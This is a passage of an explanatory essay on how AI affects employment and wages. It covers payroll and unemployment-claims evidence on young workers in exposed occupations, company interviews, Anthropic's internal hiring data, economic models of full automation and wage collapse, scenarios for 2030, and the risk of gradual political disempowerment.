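The main objection concerns timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies soon decided they had hired too many people during the pandemic. *Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet, offers the rate increases as an alternative explanation. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in doubting that AI is keeping graduates from getting their first jobs, but others have found similar timing.

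*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely people in each broad occupation are to be claiming benefits. People in occupations exposed to AI normally claim much less often than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, and the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations appear to do very badly after the release if the model leaves out interest rates. When the model includes those occupations' response to the Federal Reserve's rate, ChatGPT's release explains almost nothing more.

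Benefit claims miss many new graduates, however, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT. But those records end in December 2024. The gap in the payroll data has widened since then, while interest rates have come down from their peak, so the critique explains the start of the decline better than its continuation.

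Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several rival explanations. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026. The first column uses only firms in the data since 2018, and the second uses only those in the data since 2021.

| Adjusting for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
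|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Accounting for interest rates makes little difference to the result, but this test is weaker than it looks. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries such as construction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

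Adjusting for education matters much more. After all three adjustments, the gap in the first column could plausibly be anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, that would reduce hiring in the occupations that employ graduates. Those occupations also tend to be more exposed to AI, so the drop would be wrongly attributed to AI. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Among occupations that employ few graduates, the most exposed have also shrunk while the least exposed have grown, which favors the second explanation.

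The pandemic also distorts the comparison, because young people in less exposed jobs lost far more work in 2020 and then regained it. Young people's employment in exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 points that the pandemic rebound doesn't explain.

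The ADP sample also may not represent the country well. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration, where the Census Bureau has also changed how it weights the survey. The evidence for a large gap is therefore fairly good for office work but poor for the economy as a whole.

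### Other records

Researchers using other data have mostly found either a weaker form of the same pattern or nothing. *Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 Anthropic paper by Massenkoff and McCrory, measures exposure both by what AI could do in theory and by what people actually do with Claude. They find no rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They also find that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in exposed occupations has fallen by about 14 percent, but the drop is barely statistically significant, and some of those young people may have stayed in their old jobs or moved into other fields.

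Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, let each occupation's exposure rise as models improve, which is more realistic than a fixed score from 2023. In a version with data to mid-2026, they find that employment in exposed occupations fell among workers under 30 but not among those aged 30 to 64. When they exclude comparisons that start at the worst of the pandemic, they find no sign that exposed occupations were already losing young workers before generative AI. This finding contradicts Frank and colleagues on the point most important to the critique, though it concerns employment rather than unemployment claims.

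The strongest evidence for no effect comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved their users only about 3 percent of working time on average, far less than in the experiments, and the effect on earnings was close to zero. A second round, described by Frank and colleagues, again found no measurable effect on earnings, although by then nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them. But pay responds slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find almost no divergence in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, in firms where young people's employment has fallen.

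### Inside companies that use AI heavily

Payroll data can't show why a company hired fewer people. For *Working with AI*, Anthropic asked companies about their reasons in 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI and nine had cut outsourced work such as software development and customer service, but only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. One start-up thought it would need four times as many staff without AI.

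Most of the companies wanted more output. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised output, 19 percent cut costs and 7 percent directly helped employees, while 1 percent gave anyone more time off. Employees had noticed this, and one executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the companies gained most when they reorganized work around AI. Some gave one employee a whole process that several people used to share. Others moved staff to jobs that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. Junior lawyers used to develop their judgment by writing drafts, so some law firms now have them review AI drafts with senior lawyers.

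Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure can't be generalized to American business. The companies are also Anthropic's customers, and their managers may credit AI for a hiring freeze they would have imposed anyway. Anthropic benefits if buyers believe that its product saves labor and the public believes that it causes few layoffs, and the interviews support both beliefs. The findings may still be accurate, and the payroll data also show reduced hiring without dismissals.

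Anthropic has also studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the AI agents its employees were directing worked six hours for every hour of human work. An agent is a program that carries out a multi-step job on its own. Junior staff fell from 27 percent of new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an April survey of managers described by Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026), about a third of those in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

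These proportions describe a company that has tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff tripled too, it employs about twice as many juniors as before. A company with flat sales that made the same change in its hiring would have far fewer juniors than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), some outside researchers told the Guardian that they questioned the report's motives and framing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. One of the report's measures of output, the number of code changes each engineer submits, rose fivefold, but that doesn't mean engineers produced five times as much useful software.

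The study is more informative about what people do once agents perform most of the routine work. Agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human, so Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to building tools for agents and supervising them rose from 10 to 22 percent. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. Product designers who used to write short texts for the website handed that task to AI and now write instructions and tests for the model.

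In the task model's terms, the company automated the designers' old task and gave them a new one. Human attention also complements AI agents, since each additional agent makes an hour of a good supervisor's time more valuable. Anthropic's managers now look for autonomy and judgment more than technical expertise. *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, an article in The Decoder, quotes co-founder Jack Clark's explanation for the preference for experienced people, which is that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". But the company also has a strong reason to reduce its dependence on human attention, because that bottleneck keeps its agents idle for most of a session. Even its nontechnical employees would need about half of their working week to read everything their agents write, and they are already building tools so that they don't have to.

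## Whether full automation can be avoided

At Anthropic, human attention still limits how much AI agents get done, and the company is trying to remove that limit. Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who now also works for Anthropic, expects such efforts to succeed eventually across the whole economy. He argues that human work consists of tasks of limited complexity, because the brain is a finite computer, that AI can do ever more complex tasks, and that competition makes firms use AI wherever it is cheaper than a person. If all three claims are true, full automation, in which machines can do every task more cheaply than people, will eventually happen.

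In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) bases the claim about AI's growing reach on trends in computing. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of computing about 2.5 times as effective each year, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He has less evidence on competition, but expects consultants and car workers to lose their work sooner than civil servants, whose employers have no competitors.

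### Why wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages would change on the way to AGI, which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into elementary operations, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank these by how much computation a machine needs for each. People can do all of these operations, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time.

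As the threshold rises, the output of automated tasks becomes plentiful, and the work that still needs people becomes more valuable. But workers also crowd into fewer tasks. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to one of their examples, an economy where tasks depend heavily on one another and a fixed stock of machines can do ten times as much work as the people. Output and the wage both start at 1.

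| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage peaks when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, and has fallen 85 percent from that peak by the time they can do 91 percent. The 9 percent of tasks that still need people don't provide enough work for everyone, so some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and nobody will pay them more than a machine costs.

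Building more machines postpones the collapse, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. If there are always harder tasks left to automate, and automation proceeds slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task and machines become able to do it, wages collapse however much people save and invest. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to reach that point, the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year, while wages rise slightly and then collapse. In another, a burst of automation makes wages collapse but leaves many hard tasks unautomated, and wages start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

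The result therefore depends on whether ever harder tasks remain for people. History suggests that they might, since technology has always created new tasks. Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs only recombine old operations. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the reply and judging it, and people did all of that long before chatbots. A machine that could do every old operation could therefore do any new job as soon as the job appeared. This seems right, but the fact that the brain is finite implies only that a limit exists, not that machines will reach it soon or cheaply.

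Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once computing power could do all valuable work, a worker could earn at most the cost of the computing power needed to replace her. If $30 of computing did an hour of an accountant's work, no employer would pay her $31. Output would keep growing as the world built more computers, but wages would not, so labor's share of income would fall towards zero. (Restrepo is a frequent co-author of Acemoglu and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

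Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no computing power. If they earned less, some of them could set up a town without AI and produce what they used to. This doesn't rule out a collapse like Korinek and Suh's. The wage in the table ends no lower than it started, but workers would still have lost most of what they earned at the peak. The town would also need land and energy, and data centers would be bidding for both, though Restrepo thinks AI would make them more plentiful.

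### Comparative advantage and the supply of machines

Some economists point to comparative advantage, which explains why a country can gain from trade with a neighbor that is better at making everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in 2024 that, for the same reason, people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI outperforms them at everything.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write 10 reports, while the person could write only one. The economy therefore produces most if the machine writes and the person cooks, so the person has work even though the machine cooks ten times as fast.

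But the person's wage depends on the price of the machine. If the machine rents for $1 an hour, a machine-made meal costs 10 cents, so someone who cooks one meal an hour can't earn more than 10 cents an hour. If it rents for $200 an hour, the wage can reach $20. Comparative advantage therefore keeps people employed, but it secures a good wage only while machines are scarce. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the principle doesn't guarantee pay above what a person needs to live. Korinek points out that horses never lost their comparative advantage, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

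Smith's argument relies on computing power remaining scarce, which he expects. Restrepo's figures give this some support. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of one brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But a program that writes reports doesn't have to imitate a whole brain, and may need far less computation than the person it replaces. There could be enough computing power to automate office work long before computers match the combined capacity of human brains.

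The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that fears of mass unemployment rest on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. He reasoned that when technology makes things cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to produce. He is right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but people won't necessarily do the added work. If customers in the example want ten times as many meals and machines rent for $1, restaurants will rent more machines, and the wage will still be at most 10 cents.

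OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues, much as Andreessen does, that better AI lets businesses afford work they used to leave undone. One of its examples is OpenAI's own research staff, who now write code faster and run more experiments. By mid-August 2026, however, they were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of their own, so agents seem to have done much of the additional work.

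*AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a better version of the argument. Automation raises demand for machines and leaves workers underused, so inventors can profit from finding new uses for people. According to the essay, this incentive has kept labor's share of income in balance for over 200 years. This is a good reason to doubt that automating most tasks would ruin workers, but the incentive also depends on machines being scarce.

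### Bottlenecks, human service and supervision

A stronger reply is that a few tasks can hold back all the others. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls these tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. Software, for example, makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so by this logic unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

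One paper estimates that 87 percent of the growth in American businesses' total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. The estimate relies on a measure of past automation obtained by asking ChatGPT, which the paper itself calls "heroic". If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks that hold back output.

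In the meantime, the people who do the remaining work would be scarce and well paid, as in the upper half of the wage table. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a slow transition, but they don't show that people will keep doing the last of them. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of deciding which hypothesis to test, which people still do but which is also one of the jobs AI companies are working hardest to automate.

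Some work might remain because customers want a person to do it. Korinek lists therapy, childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, along with deciding what counts as good behavior by AI. He thinks demand for some of this work will shrink as choosing a human means giving up more quality. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

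Medicine is a convenient example of work that could be automated, because patients mainly want to get well. But people who watch a chess tournament want to see humans play, even though computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997. Restrepo's cap on wages doesn't apply to such work, because computing power can't replace a person whom customers want for being a person. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and include judges and priests among them. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. It is hard to know how many there would be, and few chess players make a living from the game.

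AI also makes mistakes, so somebody has to check its work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those involving complex code for running models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

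Suppose it takes half an hour to check an agent's result and three hours to redo a task it got wrong. At March's success rate, a researcher who tries the agent first would spend an average of 2.8 hours per task, only slightly less than the three hours she would need to do it herself. At October's rate she would spend 2.1 hours, and at a 79 percent success rate, 1.1. Unreliable AI preserves work for people, but much of that work is fixing failures, which became much less common in seven months. AI may also learn to do the checking.

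### What AI companies expect, and whether governments can steer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. So far, the payroll records show fewer young people in exposed occupations but nothing close to the losses he warned of, although his five years run until 2030. In 2024, Amodei had written that comparative advantage would keep people relevant for a while, but probably not once AI became cheap and good enough at everything.

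Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, puts more emphasis on abundance. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that AI would make most goods and services far cheaper. He proposed taxing large companies and private land at 2.5 percent of their value each year to pay every American adult an income, perhaps $13,500 a year after a decade. In June 2025 he wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but that the world would become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. Korinek objects that prices can't all fall relative to one another. If machines make labor cheap, housing, energy and food may become more expensive compared with wages. People would then need another source of income, which is roughly what Altman's tax was meant to provide.

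The start-up Mechanize openly aims at full automation. In a 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*, its founders argued that full automation is inevitable. They reasoned that inventors in different places often make the same discovery at about the same time, so if one developer refuses to build something, another will. They also argued that companies that replace workers will outcompete companies that only augment them. The founders profit if AI companies believe this, because Mechanize sells those companies simulated workplaces for training their models.

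Inventions are hard to prevent because different people often make the same one independently, but societies can still decline to use them. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023 although they still worked. A car maker that refused to automate would lose sales to competitors, but a country can keep human judges without losing trials to foreign courts. Restricting automation can greatly reduce output, however. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a government slows automation from year 14 onwards to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

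Korinek and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz have studied a milder policy of steering innovation towards technologies that raise the pay of the lowest earners. Korinek (2026) summarized their results in *Transformative AI*, a June lecture at the Bank of England. Steering is worthwhile whenever redistributing income through taxes and payments is costly. But it becomes less powerful and less desirable as labor's role in the economy declines, because changes in wages then affect people's incomes less. For a fully automated economy, Korinek recommends giving workers a small share of the much larger output.

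### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues used the task model to compare three possible paths to 2030. The examples of contract reviews and wages came from the "substantial" scenario. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. The table gives the results published in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, except for the last row, which is GDP multiplied by the labor share.

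| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, against the path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

By 2030 in the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year, almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed, and the labor share has dropped to about 45 percent, from 60 percent today. Workers together earn about $20 trillion in every scenario, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra $10 trillion in the extreme scenario compared with the modest one. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent higher.

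That 34 percent depends on the model leaving out advances in robotics. Electricians and nurses therefore become more valuable in the model, while machines never learn to do their jobs. That omission may be reasonable until 2030, but Korinek said in his June lecture that self-replicating robots would "soon" devalue physical labor too.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one on weak links, in which growth takes until 2075 to reach 2.5 percent if AI follows the historical pattern. When Anthropic surveyed almost 11,000 American adults in August, the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario, and about 10 percent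 of respondents had views in line with the extreme one.

### Political influence without work

Paying people from the proceeds of automation would solve the income problem only if those people could make sure the payments continued. Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap is about workers losing their bargaining power, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. Governments have had to respond to their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, and the companies that own it pay the taxes, governments have less reason to listen. Those companies could also use their wealth to lobby for rules that reduce people's influence further. The paper argues that this could happen gradually, without any AI rebelling or anyone intending it.

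One objection is that political institutions can outlast the economic conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, even though its government has collected enormous revenues since the 1970s from an oil industry that needs few workers. It also put much of the money into a fund for future generations. But Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, serve in its army and pay much of its tax, so its voters have never had to defend their share of the oil money without the leverage that being needed gives them.
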